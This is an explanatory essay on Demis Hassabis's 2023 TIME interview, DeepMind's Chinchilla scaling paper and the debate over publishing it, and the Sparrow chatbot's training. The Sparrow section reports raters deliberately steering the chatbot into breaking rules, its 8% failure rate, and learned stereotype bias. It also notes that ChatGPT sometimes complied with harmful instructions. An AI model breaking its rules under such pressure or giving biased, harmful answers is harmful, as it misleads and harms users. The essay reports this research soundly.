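# TIME's January 2023 interview with Demis Hassabis on caution in AI

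## The interview and its warning

TIME's *DeepMind’s CEO Helped Take AI Mainstream. Now He’s Urging Caution* (2023) is a profile of Demis Hassabis, then head of DeepMind, the London artificial intelligence laboratory owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet. TIME correspondent Billy Perrigo wrote it after an interview at DeepMind's headquarters. It appeared on 12 January 2023, six weeks after OpenAI, a rival laboratory, released its chatbot ChatGPT to the public. In the profile's central quotation, Hassabis advises the rest of the industry, "I would advocate not moving fast and breaking things."

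Hassabis's advice reverses an old Facebook slogan, "Move fast and break things." The company's programmers used it among themselves in the early years, according to Snopes' *Did Mark Zuckerberg Say, ‘Move Fast And Break Things’?*, and Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, explained it to potential investors in a 2012 letter. In the passage that CBS News printed, he argued that growing companies slow down too much because they fear mistakes more than losing opportunities. Boz, a Facebook insider, reads the slogan in *Move Fast, Break Things Explained* as an exhortation never to get comfortable. His example is the decision to open a network built for college students to everyone, which put Facebook's own product at risk because it might have driven the students away. Perrigo interprets the slogan more harshly, as encouragement to release technology first and fix the problems later, and he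 recalls how unprepared Facebook was when disinformation, hate speech and incitement to genocide appeared on its platform. Hassabis's remark depends on Perrigo's interpretation, in which the harm falls on people outside the company.

### Hassabis and DeepMind

Hassabis was 46 when the profile appeared. At 12 he had been the second-best chess player in the world for his age. He later helped build the video game Theme Park, took up neuroscience, and co-founded DeepMind in 2010 to pursue artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as a system with all the cognitive abilities humans have. He shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in chemistry. In August 2026 he stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind, as the laboratory is now called, and became its chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist (Nolan, 2026, *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*).

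DeepMind made its name with games, mainly using reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and gradually learns to favour those that earn rewards. An early program played Breakout, an Atari game in which a bat knocks a ball against a wall of tiles. The program had no built-in strategy. In a talk transcribed by The Singju Post, Hassabis recalled that it surprised its makers by sending the ball behind the wall, a safer way to clear the tiles. AlphaGo applied the same approach to the board game Go. It first learned from human games, then played itself millions of times, strengthening the choices that led to wins and weakening the others. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, four games to one, when forecasters had thought such a result was a decade away. DeepMind later turned to biology with AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape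 from its sequence of amino acids. By the summer of 2022 AlphaFold had predicted the shapes of nearly all the proteins known to science, about 200 million, and DeepMind made the results available for free.

Google bought DeepMind in 2014 for about $500 million, after its executives had seen the Breakout program, and Hassabis turned down a larger offer from Facebook. He told TIME that one reason was Google's willingness to accept DeepMind's "red lines", which ruled out certain uses of its technology. The founders also wanted Google's money for talent and computing power. In Fortune's *How Demis Hassabis is leading Google through an innovator’s dilemma* (2026), Hassabis emphasized the computing power, saying that joining Google would speed up progress towards AGI. The two motives are compatible, but since he sold his company partly to reach AGI sooner, it would be odd to read his warning as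 opposition to fast research as such.

Alan Eustace, the Google executive who led the scouting trip, remembered Hassabis as preoccupied with the dangers of AI from their first conversation. Hassabis wanted to understand the effects on society, Eustace said, "before the technology was invented, not after the technology was deployed." Eustace is a friendly source, since he was a party to the deal, and he was speaking about a decade later. Still, his account suggests that Hassabis's caution long predated the interview.

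OpenAI began in 2015 with money from Elon Musk and Peter Thiel, early investors in DeepMind. It relied less on games and more on training neural networks on huge amounts of internet material. This is the method behind language models, which learn to predict text and can then answer questions and hold conversations. DeepMind and Google were doing similar research, but Perrigo writes that they kept it private, while OpenAI was more willing to let the public use what it built.

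OpenAI (2022) explained that willingness in the post that launched ChatGPT. It described a policy of "iterative deployment", which meant releasing a system, learning from its use, and applying the lessons to the next one. Access was free during what the company called a research preview, and OpenAI asked users to report bad answers, hoping to find faults that the developers did not know about. It also acknowledged that ChatGPT sometimes produced convincing falsehoods and sometimes complied with harmful instructions. The argument for this practice is that a small team cannot foresee everything millions of people will try, but it also means that those people encounter the faults before anyone has fixed them. DeepMind had released AlphaFold for free, but it had not released a conversational system to the general public.

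### Before or after ChatGPT

OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 (Willison, 2025). Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, announced it that day as an early demo with many limitations. Perrigo's article followed 43 days later, when ChatGPT was being widely discussed, and readers would naturally have taken its warning to be about the chatbot.

The interview, however, took place before ChatGPT was released. Perrigo (2025), in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military*, which introduces a second conversation between the two men, places the earlier one in November 2022, "just a few weeks before the release of ChatGPT." He attributes to that meeting Hassabis's remarks about moving fast and about inequality, and his comparison of some researchers to careless experimentalists. The core of the warning therefore predates the launch, and Hassabis cannot have made it out of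 resentment at a competitor's success. Few people foresaw that success. Willison quotes Greg Brockman of OpenAI recalling that the company's own staff were not "enamored" of ChatGPT. But Hassabis could still have had OpenAI's policy in mind, because it was older than ChatGPT. The launch post mentions lessons from two earlier systems, GPT-3 and Codex.

Other parts of the article must date from after the launch. They include the passages on ChatGPT going viral in December 2022 and drawing criticism for racism and misinformation, and on its confident false statements. They also include the explanation that DeepMind was holding back its own chatbot, Sparrow, while it worked on features that ChatGPT lacked, such as citing sources. A ranking of the corporations that spent most on lobbying in 2022 was probably written at the same late stage.

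The Sparrow passage is harder to date because it contains a quotation. Directly after the comparison with ChatGPT, Hassabis says, "It's right to be cautious on that front." He may have said this in November about citing sources in general, and Perrigo may have added the comparison when he wrote the article. Or the two may have spoken again in December or January. The article does not date individual quotations, and nothing in the 2025 interview shows when he made the remark. The date matters because a remark from November would be evidence of a plan DeepMind had formed without pressure from ChatGPT, while one from January would be an explanation of why DeepMind was behind.

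### What Hassabis warned of

Perrigo mixes Hassabis's words with his own, often within a sentence, and tends to paraphrase the stronger statements. The article reports that AI is "on the cusp" of producing tools that could do civilisation grave harm, but only the words "on the cusp" are in quotation marks. The phrase implies that the danger is near but doesn't specify how near, or which tools Hassabis had in mind. Perrigo gives concrete cases without attributing any of them to Hassabis: a drug-design system that its makers found could design deadly chemicals just as easily, a model trained to produce hate speech, and the worry inside AI laboratories that hostile states might use AI for hacking campaigns or to infer nuclear secrets.

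Hassabis said that AI will be among the most powerful technologies ever and that "we need to be careful", but that "not everybody is thinking about those things." He compared such people to experimentalists, "many of whom don't realize they're holding dangerous material." He was accusing them of ignorance, not recklessness or greed. The comparison implies that AI researchers should study what they have before going further, as a chemist should with an unknown substance. Eustace remembered him wanting the same approach a decade earlier. It is doubtful that the accusation fits Hassabis's competitors, since OpenAI publicly listed ChatGPT's known faults on the day it released the system. A laboratory that publishes a list of hazards and goes ahead has weighed the risk differently, which is a different failing from ignorance, if it is a failing at all.

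"Worse still, Hassabis points out, we are the guinea pigs," Perrigo writes, again without putting "guinea pigs" in quotation marks. This part of the warning applies most directly to public release. In a laboratory, the experimenter takes some of the risk, whereas a consumer product spreads it to people who never agreed to be part of a trial, including some who never use the product.

In the quotations, Hassabis asks for care. Perrigo first describes this, fairly accurately, as a plea to competitors to proceed with more caution than before. Later in the article he refers to "Hassabis's calls for the AI race to slow down", though he never quotes Hassabis asking for that. Perrigo's reading has some basis, since the slogan contains the words "moving fast", but people who object to moving fast and breaking things usually object to releasing a product before anyone has checked it. A company can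 train ever stronger models at full speed and still test each one thoroughly before release.

If Hassabis was asking for care, only a careless release would go against his own advice. If he was asking the field to slow down, so would anything that helped other laboratories go faster. Perrigo uses the phrase in this second sense, to introduce DeepMind's decision to publish Chinchilla, its research on training language models more efficiently.

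Hassabis also left out many specifics. He named no competitor; Perrigo is the one who mentions OpenAI. He did not say what ability or test result should lead a developer to stop or hold a system back. He proposed no law, licence or agreement between companies, and the only change in practice he suggested was that laboratories might have to publish less of their research. A warning this general is hard to disagree with, and almost anything a developer did would comply with it. But a magazine profile is a poor place for a policy proposal, and Perrigo chose which remarks to print.

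### Who would share in the wealth

Hassabis was also hopeful about AGI, which he said would be "epoch-defining". Perrigo likens it to the harnessing of electricity. Hassabis wanted the wealth it created to go to as many people as possible, ideally all of humanity. He liked the idea of a universal basic income, a regular payment from the state to every citizen, and of universal basic services, state-funded necessities such as housing and transport. He argued that there should be less room for inequality in a world of "radical abundance". Perrigo remarks that Hassabis did not explain how such an economy would work.

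Perrigo quotes a reply from Paris Marx, host of the podcast *Tech Won't Save Us*. Marx said that large corporations, including DeepMind's owner, Alphabet, have to maximise value for their shareholders and have no interest in redistributing wealth when their purpose is to accumulate it. Marx added that "what we lack is the political will" to redistribute wealth or address the climate crisis, not the technology. Perrigo supports the point with lobbying figures showing that Alphabet was among the 20 corporations that spent the most on influencing American lawmakers in 2022.

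The obvious counterexample, AlphaFold, does not refute Marx. Alphabet paid for it and scientists everywhere use it for free, but Hassabis was talking about income, which a company can keep while giving away a scientific database.

When Perrigo interviewed Hassabis again in 2025, he read him the remark about abundance and asked how redistribution could happen without a political revolution. Hassabis replied that he had not spent much time on the question, though he probably should, and that leading economists ought to be working on it. He then explained what he meant by abundance. If AI helps deliver fusion power, much better batteries and new superconductors, he argued, energy would cost next to nothing. People could then desalinate seawater wherever they need it and split water into hydrogen and oxygen for rocket fuel, which would open up asteroid mining. Resource scarcity, which he considered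 a major source of both conflict and inequality, would largely disappear.

Perrigo objected that this did not address inequality, because somebody would own the asteroids and land would still be finite. Hassabis partly agreed. He said that people might still want power, that politics would have to deal with that, and that the new conditions would probably call for a new political philosophy. Perrigo then suggested that citizens had won democracy partly because they could withhold their labour, a power that AGI might take from them. "Maybe," Hassabis answered, and wondered whether something better than democracy might follow. He explained how there could be more to share, but he had no more to offer in 2025 than in 2022 on Marx's question of what would make the owners share it.

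### Reception

Much of the press focused on the chatbot and passed over both the hope and the warning. The Independent's *DeepMind’s AI chatbot can do things that ChatGPT cannot, CEO claims* (2023) put the call for care in its subheading. Its headline attributes to Hassabis a comparison that Perrigo makes in his own voice in the profile. TechRadar's *Google's DeepMind says it'll launch a more grown-up ChatGPT rival soon* (2023) made a larger error. Hassabis had said that DeepMind was considering a "private beta", a trial for selected users, some time in 2023. TechRadar reported this correctly but a few paragraphs later described a "public beta" as imminent.

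The interest arose because, as the AI news site The Decoder pointed out, a chatbot of its own would be a departure for DeepMind, which had until then mainly done research that Google turned into products. The Algorithmic Bridge's *DeepMind's Sparrow vs OpenAI's ChatGPT* asked readers whether they had heard of Sparrow before the interview, and why DeepMind had held back when it had such a system first. It said Sparrow was obscure because most people care little about AI research but a great deal about whether they can use the result.

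Readers who worried about the risks of advanced AI chose different passages. On two online forums where they gather, posters quoted the remarks on dangerous material, the terms of the sale to Google, the Chinchilla decision and DeepMind's internal ethics committee, mostly without comment. One poster cautioned that business leaders commonly treat press interviews as an easy way to calm public doubts without doing anything.

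## Chinchilla and the limits of open publication

*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022), which Perrigo called "a blueprint for a faster engine", asks how a developer should use a fixed amount of compute, the calculation available for training. DeepMind published the paper on 29 March 2022, and it is known as Chinchilla, after the model the researchers built to test their answer.

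### Dividing a training budget

A developer can use compute to train a larger model, with more parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it), or to train on more tokens (pieces of text). Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes C ≈ 6ND arithmetic operations, because each parameter requires about two operations per token to make a prediction and four more to work out the correction. With C fixed, a model twice as large can train on only half as much text.

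In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI concluded that a developer with ten times the compute should make the model 5.5 times larger but use only 1.8 times as much text. Developers followed this advice, and by early 2022 they were training most of the largest models on about 300 billion tokens, whatever their size. They trained one model with 530 billion parameters on only 270 billion tokens.

Hoffmann and his colleagues trained more than 400 models, ranging from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters. They measured each model's loss, which is lower the better it predicts the next token, and estimated the best division in three ways:

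- They trained models of various sizes for four different lengths of time each. For any given amount of compute, they could then see which run had reached the lowest loss.
- They fixed nine compute budgets and trained models of different sizes on each. Plotted against model size, the loss formed a valley, because small models lacked capacity and large ones had seen too little text. The bottom of the valley marked the best size for that budget.
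- They fitted a formula to all the results, L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β. E is the loss that would remain even for a perfect model, since nobody can predict text with certainty. The second term is the penalty for a limited model and the third the penalty for limited text.

Each method gives two exponents, a and b. The best N grows in proportion to C^a, and the best D grows in proportion to C^b.

| Estimate | a (model size) | b (training text) |
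|---|---|---|
| Training curves | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Fixed budgets | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| Fitted formula | 0.46 | 0.54 |
| Kaplan and colleagues (2020) | 0.73 | 0.27 |

When both exponents are 0.5, ten times the compute calls for a model about 3.2 times larger and about 3.2 times as much text.

### Gopher against Chinchilla

DeepMind had followed the old advice itself. Its largest language model, Gopher, had 280 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, which took 6 × (280 × 10⁹) × (300 × 10⁹), or about 5.0 × 10²³ operations. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, which took about 5.9 × 10²³ operations. By the paper's more detailed count, the two compute budgets were equal. Chinchilla trained on 20 tokens per parameter, compared with about one for Gopher. The Chinchilla team estimated that a model of Gopher's size would have been the right choice only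 with 17 times Gopher's compute budget.

The fitted formula attributes most of Gopher's avoidable loss to limited training text. With the coefficients printed in the paper, it predicts a loss of about 1.99 for Gopher and 1.94 for Chinchilla, and 1.69 of each is unavoidable. Gopher's remaining 0.30 consists of 0.05 from its limited size and 0.25 from its limited text. Chinchilla's smaller size adds 0.03 to the loss, but its additional text reduces it by 0.09.

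That small difference in loss came with a large difference in ability. On MMLU, a test of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.5%, more than 7 points above Gopher. Professional-standard forecasters had expected the best model of June 2023 to reach 63.4%, so Chinchilla passed that score more than a year early. Some of its advantage on other tests may have come from answers in its training data, which contained over four times as much text as Gopher's. Hoffmann and his colleagues acknowledged this, so they gave more weight to tests such as MMLU. They also had only two large training runs to compare.

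Running a finished model takes about two operations per parameter for each token. Chinchilla had a quarter of Gopher's parameters, so it also needed about a quarter of the compute per token and about a quarter of the memory. For the ethics board's purposes, this matters as much as the test scores, because a firm that applied the finding could train a better model on the same budget and then serve it to more people on smaller hardware.

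### Corrections and confirmations

Other researchers have since corrected many of the paper's details without overturning its main advice. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed the data from the published plots and found that, in the third method, the fitting program had stopped too early and rounding had distorted the printed coefficients. The stated margins of error were also implausibly narrow, because they would have required over 600,000 experiments and DeepMind had probably run fewer than 500. With the errors corrected, the third method agreed with the other two. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) repeated the check, reading the plots more precisely, and again got an exponent of about 0.50, with a margin of error more than forty times as wide as the original one.

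In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025), Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues noticed that the parameter counts in the Chinchilla paper differed by up to 15.2% from those implied by the model designs it described. They reran the analysis with three different counts and got about 20 tokens per parameter each time. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) cites work by Czech and colleagues on systematic biases in the second method, in which DeepMind fitted curves to its valleys.

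DeepMind's explanation of Kaplan's error has held up less well. Hoffmann and his colleagues partly blamed Kaplan's team for using one learning-rate schedule for runs of every length. The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the parameters, and developers normally lower it as a run proceeds. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) reproduced the old result and found that careful lowering of the learning rate was not essential. They traced the gap to three other causes, including uncounted computation in a model's last layer and settings not tuned for each model size. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) attributes much of the gap to Kaplan's use of small models and his decision not to count the parameters that represent the vocabulary.

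The largest change in practice comes from counting the compute a model uses after release, which the original calculation ignored. *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (Sardana, Portes and colleagues, 2024) added two operations per parameter for every token the released model handles. If a developer wants the quality of a 13-billion-parameter Chinchilla-style model and expects it to process 2 trillion tokens in its lifetime, training a 7-billion-parameter model for longer reaches the same quality with 17% less total compute. Developers now go much further. Meta trained the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on roughly 1,900 tokens per parameter, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). Twenty tokens per parameter is still the best ratio for a developer who cares only about training compute, but few companies with a popular product are in that position.

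### "We weren't the only people to know"

Hassabis told TIME that DeepMind's internal ethics board, a committee of its own staff, had discussed whether releasing the research would be unethical because less scrupulous companies might use it to release more powerful systems without firm guardrails. One reason for going ahead, he said, was that "we weren't the only people to know." The profile doesn't give the others. His account is the only one of the discussion, and he gave it at least seven months after publication, but he had been close to the work and is thanked in the paper for comments on the manuscript. The paper's closing discussion covers toxic language, bias and private information in larger datasets, but not the danger the board debated.

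Hassabis's reason, that other people already knew the method, is relevant to how much publication added, but its strength depends on who those people were. It has no bearing on whether the result was dangerous, because the method gives every developer a stronger model for the same money, however many people already know it.

OpenAI was probably among them. In 2021 Altman told an online meeting that GPT-4 would not be much larger than GPT-3 but would need far more compute, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI*. Under C ≈ 6ND, using much more compute on a model of similar size means training it on much more text, as Chinchilla recommends. The evidence is second-hand, from notes that an attendee posted and then removed at Altman's request, and Altman also expected gains from better data and algorithms. *Is the scaling race finally on*, a 2022 forum post, interpreted OpenAI's hints the same way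 and suggested that the company's competitors had meanwhile wasted compute on oversized models.

Anthropic is a less certain case. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) describes models of up to 52 billion parameters that the company had trained on 400 billion tokens, about eight per parameter for the largest. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (June 2022) lists an Anthropic model of the same size trained on 850 billion tokens, or 16 per parameter, which is close to Chinchilla's ratio. But Anthropic trained its 800-million-parameter model on the same number of tokens, which suggests that it was using one large dataset for all its models instead of increasing the data with model size.

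Other developers evidently did not know this, or had not acted on it. The same June 2022 list includes PaLM, from Google, which owned DeepMind. PaLM had 540 billion parameters and a training budget of 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations, which implies about 770 billion tokens, or 1.4 per parameter. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) lists Meta's OPT, released in May 2022, with 175 billion parameters and 180 billion tokens. Developers must have planned both models before the paper came out, so the models are evidence of what developers knew at that time, not of how they responded to the paper.

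In February 2023 Meta introduced a family of models with up to 65 billion parameters. *LLaMA* (2023) cites the Chinchilla result as the reason to prefer smaller models and more data. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) again credits research on scaling, including DeepMind's, for a model smaller than PaLM and much better. This shows that a large, well-funded competitor learned something from the paper, though it doesn't make Meta one of the unscrupulous firms the board had in mind. Such knowledge also spreads beyond its first readers. *Drivers of large language model diffusion* concludes that from May 2022 people obtained models like GPT-3 mostly because somebody had replicated one and published it.

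If OpenAI did know in 2021, it kept quiet, and DeepMind's paper turned a private advantage of one or two laboratories into common knowledge. The paper would then have informed the firms outside that small group, which were the ones that concerned the board. So the fact that others knew is a weak reason for publishing unless they were about to publish too or the secret was about to leak.

A better defence is that outsiders could have found the result fairly soon. The largest budget in DeepMind's second method was 3 × 10²¹ operations, about half a percent of the compute used to train Gopher, and Hoffmann and colleagues describe their methods as "easy to reproduce". In a 2022 forum exchange, a commenter objecting to a popular explanation of the paper by the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist thought that the major laboratories had already worked out the result, and that newer ones might have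 needed experiments taking a couple of months of staff time. Nostalgebraist replied that people interested in the subject had been sharing the paper since the day it appeared. The estimate of a couple of months is a guess, and it holds only if somebody already doubted the accepted rule. But if it is roughly right, DeepMind gave less scrupulous firms a head start of months and spared everyone else a good deal of waste. That seems a defensible trade, though it isn't the one Hassabis described.

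### Freeloaders

Hassabis suggested, in TIME's paraphrase, that the AI industry's habit of publishing its findings openly might soon need to end. He said DeepMind would have to start thinking about "the freeloaders", meaning "people who are reading but not contributing to that information base". He included nation states among them but declined to name any, saying only that "it's pretty obvious, who you might think".

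The complaint about freeloaders is that they give nothing back, while the ethics board feared what readers might do with the research. These are separate problems, since a careful company that published nothing would be a freeloader without being much of a danger. They overlap in the case of a hostile government, which may be why Hassabis moved so easily from one to the other. Chinchilla came out of the exchange of research he was defending. OpenAI had published advice on scaling, and DeepMind found it wrong and published a correction. Outsiders then found errors in DeepMind's paper by working from its plots.

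### From misuse to competitive advantage

In February 2023, soon after the interview, Google's longtime head of AI, Jeff Dean, told his staff to hold off sharing their work outside the company, according to a Washington Post report excerpted in Slashdot's *Google Shared AI Knowledge With the World*. His department had published nearly 500 studies since 2019. Under the new policy, researchers could release a paper only after Google had a chance to use the findings in products, according to Fox Business' *Google, OpenAI to restrict public AI research releases as competition heats up*. Dean was addressing Google's own researchers, not those at DeepMind, which was a separate laboratory until it merged with one of Google's research groups that April.

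Two years later the Financial Times reported restrictions on publishing research at Google DeepMind. Seven current and former DeepMind scientists told the newspaper about stricter vetting and more bureaucracy, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Researchers now needed several approvals before publishing, and some papers faced a six-month embargo, according to the summary of the report in *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025). Mora writes in *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models* that the delays applied to generative AI research the company considered "strategic" or sensitive.

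The scientists attributed the rules to competition, and the details support them. A six-month delay gives a product team a useful lead, but a finding that would help a reckless developer would still help one six months later. According to the researchers cited in Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*, DeepMind also held back work that showed Google's models performing poorly, which protects Google's reputation but does nothing to prevent misuse. They said it held back research on weaknesses in OpenAI's models too, which is harder to explain unless the company wanted to keep OpenAI from publishing similar papers in return. The sources may have had grievances, as people who leave a laboratory or cannot publish often do. Even so, the reasons they gave are much closer to Hassabis's remark about freeloaders than to the question his ethics board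 had discussed.

Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, chief executive of Iris.ai, a Norwegian company that builds AI tools for science, told The Next Web that the change marked "the end of an era of openness and collaboration in AI research". She argued that researchers in every industry would have less access to DeepMind's work, and she found it hard to imagine the company releasing another AlphaFold so readily. Chinchilla would have been a better example than AlphaFold, because the reported embargo concerned generative AI and a protein database reveals little that would help OpenAI compete. Chinchilla is the kind of paper that the new rules would delay, and it has helped other developers avoid wasting a great deal of compute.

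Hassabis largely conceded the commercial motive in January 2026. "There's so much commercial pressure," he told Albergotti (2026) in *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress*, an interview for the news site Semafor. He said companies could no longer share some things as openly, "which is a shame on the one hand, but it's understandable". Albergotti lists the retreat from open research and shortages of memory chips among the things holding the industry back. Hassabis said the slower pace "may be a good thing", because there was a lot to think through and not much time before AGI.

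Secrecy that companies adopted to win might therefore slow the whole field, and Hassabis could welcome that effect even if he did not choose secrecy for that reason. But the effect is unreliable, because each laboratory still has its own discoveries and every incentive to use them quickly. Outsiders also lose the chance to check the work. Secrecy may hardly slow progress at all. People at other leading laboratories usually told Albergotti that it makes no difference, because staff move between companies so quickly that the research might as well be public.

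## Sparrow, the chatbot DeepMind held back

DeepMind announced its own chatbot, Sparrow, on 22 September 2022, ten weeks before OpenAI launched ChatGPT. Sparrow answers questions, looks up evidence on the web and follows a list of written rules. The announcement, *Building safer dialogue agents* (2022), describes it as a "research model and proof of concept". *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022) explains how DeepMind built and tested it. Hassabis is one of the paper's authors, listed as a research adviser, so he was well placed to know Sparrow's faults.

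### Training with rules and raters

The team started with Chinchilla, the 70-billion-parameter model, and gave it a prompt, which is text placed before each conversation for the model to continue. The prompt described a polite, knowledgeable assistant and included a sample conversation in which the assistant refuses to explain a tingling leg and recommends a doctor. Prompting required no further training and produced a usable chatbot, which served as the baseline for all the later work.

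The researchers then wrote 23 rules. Sparrow must not threaten or insult people, claim to have a body or feelings, offer financial advice, or repeat itself unnecessarily. Each rule is short and makes sense on its own, so a rater can apply it without the others. The baseline seldom produced harmful language unless a user provoked it, so the team based most of the rules on harm on published research rather than observed failures. An in-house lawyer helped word the rules on medical, legal and financial advice.

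Paid raters in the United Kingdom read unfinished conversations and chose the best of several possible replies. In a separate task, they tried to steer the chatbot into breaking a single rule they had been given, and recorded whether they had succeeded. Focusing on one rule led raters to faults they would otherwise have overlooked, such as giving financial advice. Specific rules also made their judgements more consistent. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, agreement was 0.53 when raters judged conversations against specific rules and 0.37 when they judged whether the same conversations were harmful in general.

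The team used this work to train two reward models, which predict human judgements so that a person doesn't have to read every reply. The preference reward model gives each reply a score, R. The gap between two replies' scores gives the predicted chance that raters will choose the higher-scoring one, which is 73% for a gap of one point. The rule reward model takes a conversation and a rule, and estimates the probability that Sparrow broke the rule.

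Before reinforcement learning, the team trained Chinchilla directly on replies that raters preferred and that broke no rules. During reinforcement learning, Sparrow generated both the user's side and its own in conversations that began with questions from a dataset, exchanges between raters and the chatbot, or hostile questions generated by Chinchilla. Each answer received a reward equal to the preference score plus the average rule score, minus small penalties for length and a large one for bad formatting. A further penalty kept the model close to its starting point.

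Both kinds of reward were necessary. When the researchers trained a version on preference alone, raters liked its replies much more, but it also broke the rules more often. A chatbot that refuses every question does no harm but is useless, and users can easily get harmful replies from one that always tries to please.

### Finding evidence and choosing a reply

Sparrow looks things up by writing a search query, which a program sends to Google. The program takes a passage of up to 500 characters from a result and adds it to the conversation, so Sparrow can draw on it when writing a reply. The user sees the passage beside the answer and can check the answer against it.

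Sparrow drafts eight replies for each turn, four of them without searching. For the other four, it writes two search queries, takes two results from each, and drafts one reply from each result. The reward models score all eight, and the user sees the highest-scoring one. This selection also determines whether the user sees evidence, which would be pointless in reply to a greeting.

The score is

e^R / (e^R + e^A) × (r₁ × r₂ × … × rₙ)^(1/n)

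where A is the average preference score and each r is the estimated probability that the reply follows one of the n rules. The first part is roughly the chance that raters would prefer this reply to an average one. The second is the geometric mean of the rule scores.

Suppose one reply is a point above average in preference, which gives 0.731, but has a rule score of only 0.60, for a total of 0.439. An average reply gets 0.5 for preference, and with a rule score of 0.95 its total is 0.475. Sparrow shows the second reply, which is duller but safer, because its total is higher.

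The formula is less strict about a single bad violation. If a reply has a 99% chance of breaking one rule and no chance of breaking the other 22, according to the rule model, its geometric mean is 0.01^(1/23), or about 0.82. If raters also like it one point more than average, it scores 0.60 and beats an average reply that breaks no rules, which scores 0.50. Disqualifying replies for any clear violation would rule this one out, but mistakes by the rule model would then cause more refusals.

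### What the tests found

Raters judged whether each reply was plausible and whether the passage shown as evidence supported it. When Sparrow gave evidence for a factual answer, the answer met both criteria 78% of the time.

| System | Plausible and supported |
|---|---|
| Prompted Chinchilla, always searching | 61% |
| Prompted Chinchilla, choosing when to search | 70% |
| Prompted Chinchilla, best of eight replies | 71% |
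| Chinchilla trained on good replies, best of eight | 76% |
| Sparrow | 78% |

Much of the improvement came from drafting eight replies and from training on good examples. Reinforcement learning added two points, within the margin of error. The figure for Sparrow comes from 220 replies and doesn't measure truth, since a web page can support a false claim. In a smaller check, the researchers themselves looked up the facts in 100 ordinary conversations and judged about 80% of Sparrow's answers true or mostly true. They added that anyone looking for errors would easily find them.

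Raters who tried to make Sparrow break a specific rule succeeded in 8% of conversations. The prompted baseline broke rules about three times as often, according to DeepMind. The test covered 18 of the 23 rules, leaving out those on helpfulness and a general rule against harm. The rate would presumably be lower in ordinary use, since most users don't try to break a chatbot, but a public service with millions of users would also attract many who do.

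The average hides some failures. Training brought no improvement on the rules against stereotypes, microaggressions, insults, medical advice and legal advice. Glaese and colleagues suggested three causes:

- Sparrow often found persuasive web pages to support medical answers or even stereotypes.
- The team had collected less data on sensitive rules, to protect the raters who would have to read and write the offensive material.
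- Many of the people who chose the best replies had never worked with the rules and may have rewarded violations without knowing it.

The shortage of data can't be the whole explanation. The rule against sexual aggression had the fewest ratings, 284, yet it isn't among the five, while the rule on medical advice had 1,168.

Training also strengthened some biases. One test asks questions about people from different social groups without giving enough information to answer, so the right response is "I don't know". The prompted baseline got 87% of these right and the trained model 65%. The trained model's guesses tended to follow the stereotype, and its bias score was 0.10, up from 0.05 for the baseline, where 0 means no bias and 1 means that every answer follows the stereotype. Raters who reward informative replies may train a model to avoid saying "I don't know", although the researchers did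 not test that explanation. This bias can develop without any single reply breaking a rule, and a reward model that scores one conversation at a time cannot detect a pattern that appears only across thousands.

### The risks DeepMind had already listed

Many of Sparrow's rules draw on an earlier DeepMind study, *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2021), which described 21 risks in six areas: discrimination and toxic language; leaks of private or dangerous information; misinformation; malicious use; harms from human-like conversation; and wider effects on jobs, access and the environment. For instance, the rules against claiming a body, feelings or a life history come from the risk, described in the study, that people will trust a human-like machine too much. Several of the study's researchers also worked on Sparrow.

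In TIME, Perrigo used the same study to explain that tools like ChatGPT could, in the wrong hands, spread disinformation, help governments with censorship or surveillance, and perpetuate stereotypes. Sparrow offered little protection against any of these dangers. Its rules addressed discrimination, misinformation and human-like conversation, but none specifically dealt with users who want help with propaganda or surveillance. Its rule against stereotypes was one of the five on which training made no difference.

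DeepMind's researchers chose Sparrow's rules to test their method, and wrote that the set would "require substantial expansion and refinement before real-world usage". This is clear evidence that DeepMind did not consider Sparrow ready for the public in September 2022.

### Why DeepMind waited

Four months later, TIME reported that DeepMind was considering a private beta and attributed the delay to features such as citing sources. Yet Sparrow could already show its sources in September. In March 2023, Axios' *AI leader says field's new territory is promising but risky* said DeepMind was still developing citation.

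Both accounts make sense if the remaining work was to make Sparrow's citations reliable. Sparrow used only one passage at a time, so it could not compare or combine sources. The team had not studied which websites deserve trust. Sparrow often copied its passage word for word, and in more than a fifth of cases the answer and its evidence failed the raters' test. These were serious faults in a system whose main advantage over ChatGPT was supposed to be checkable answers.

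In VentureBeat's *Why DeepMind isn't deploying its new AI chatbot*, Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher who helped supervise the project, said that Sparrow would need many more rules and would have to work across languages and cultures. He also said that DeepMind's researchers could not be the only people deciding the rules. The team expected to need a new design to handle hundreds or thousands of them.

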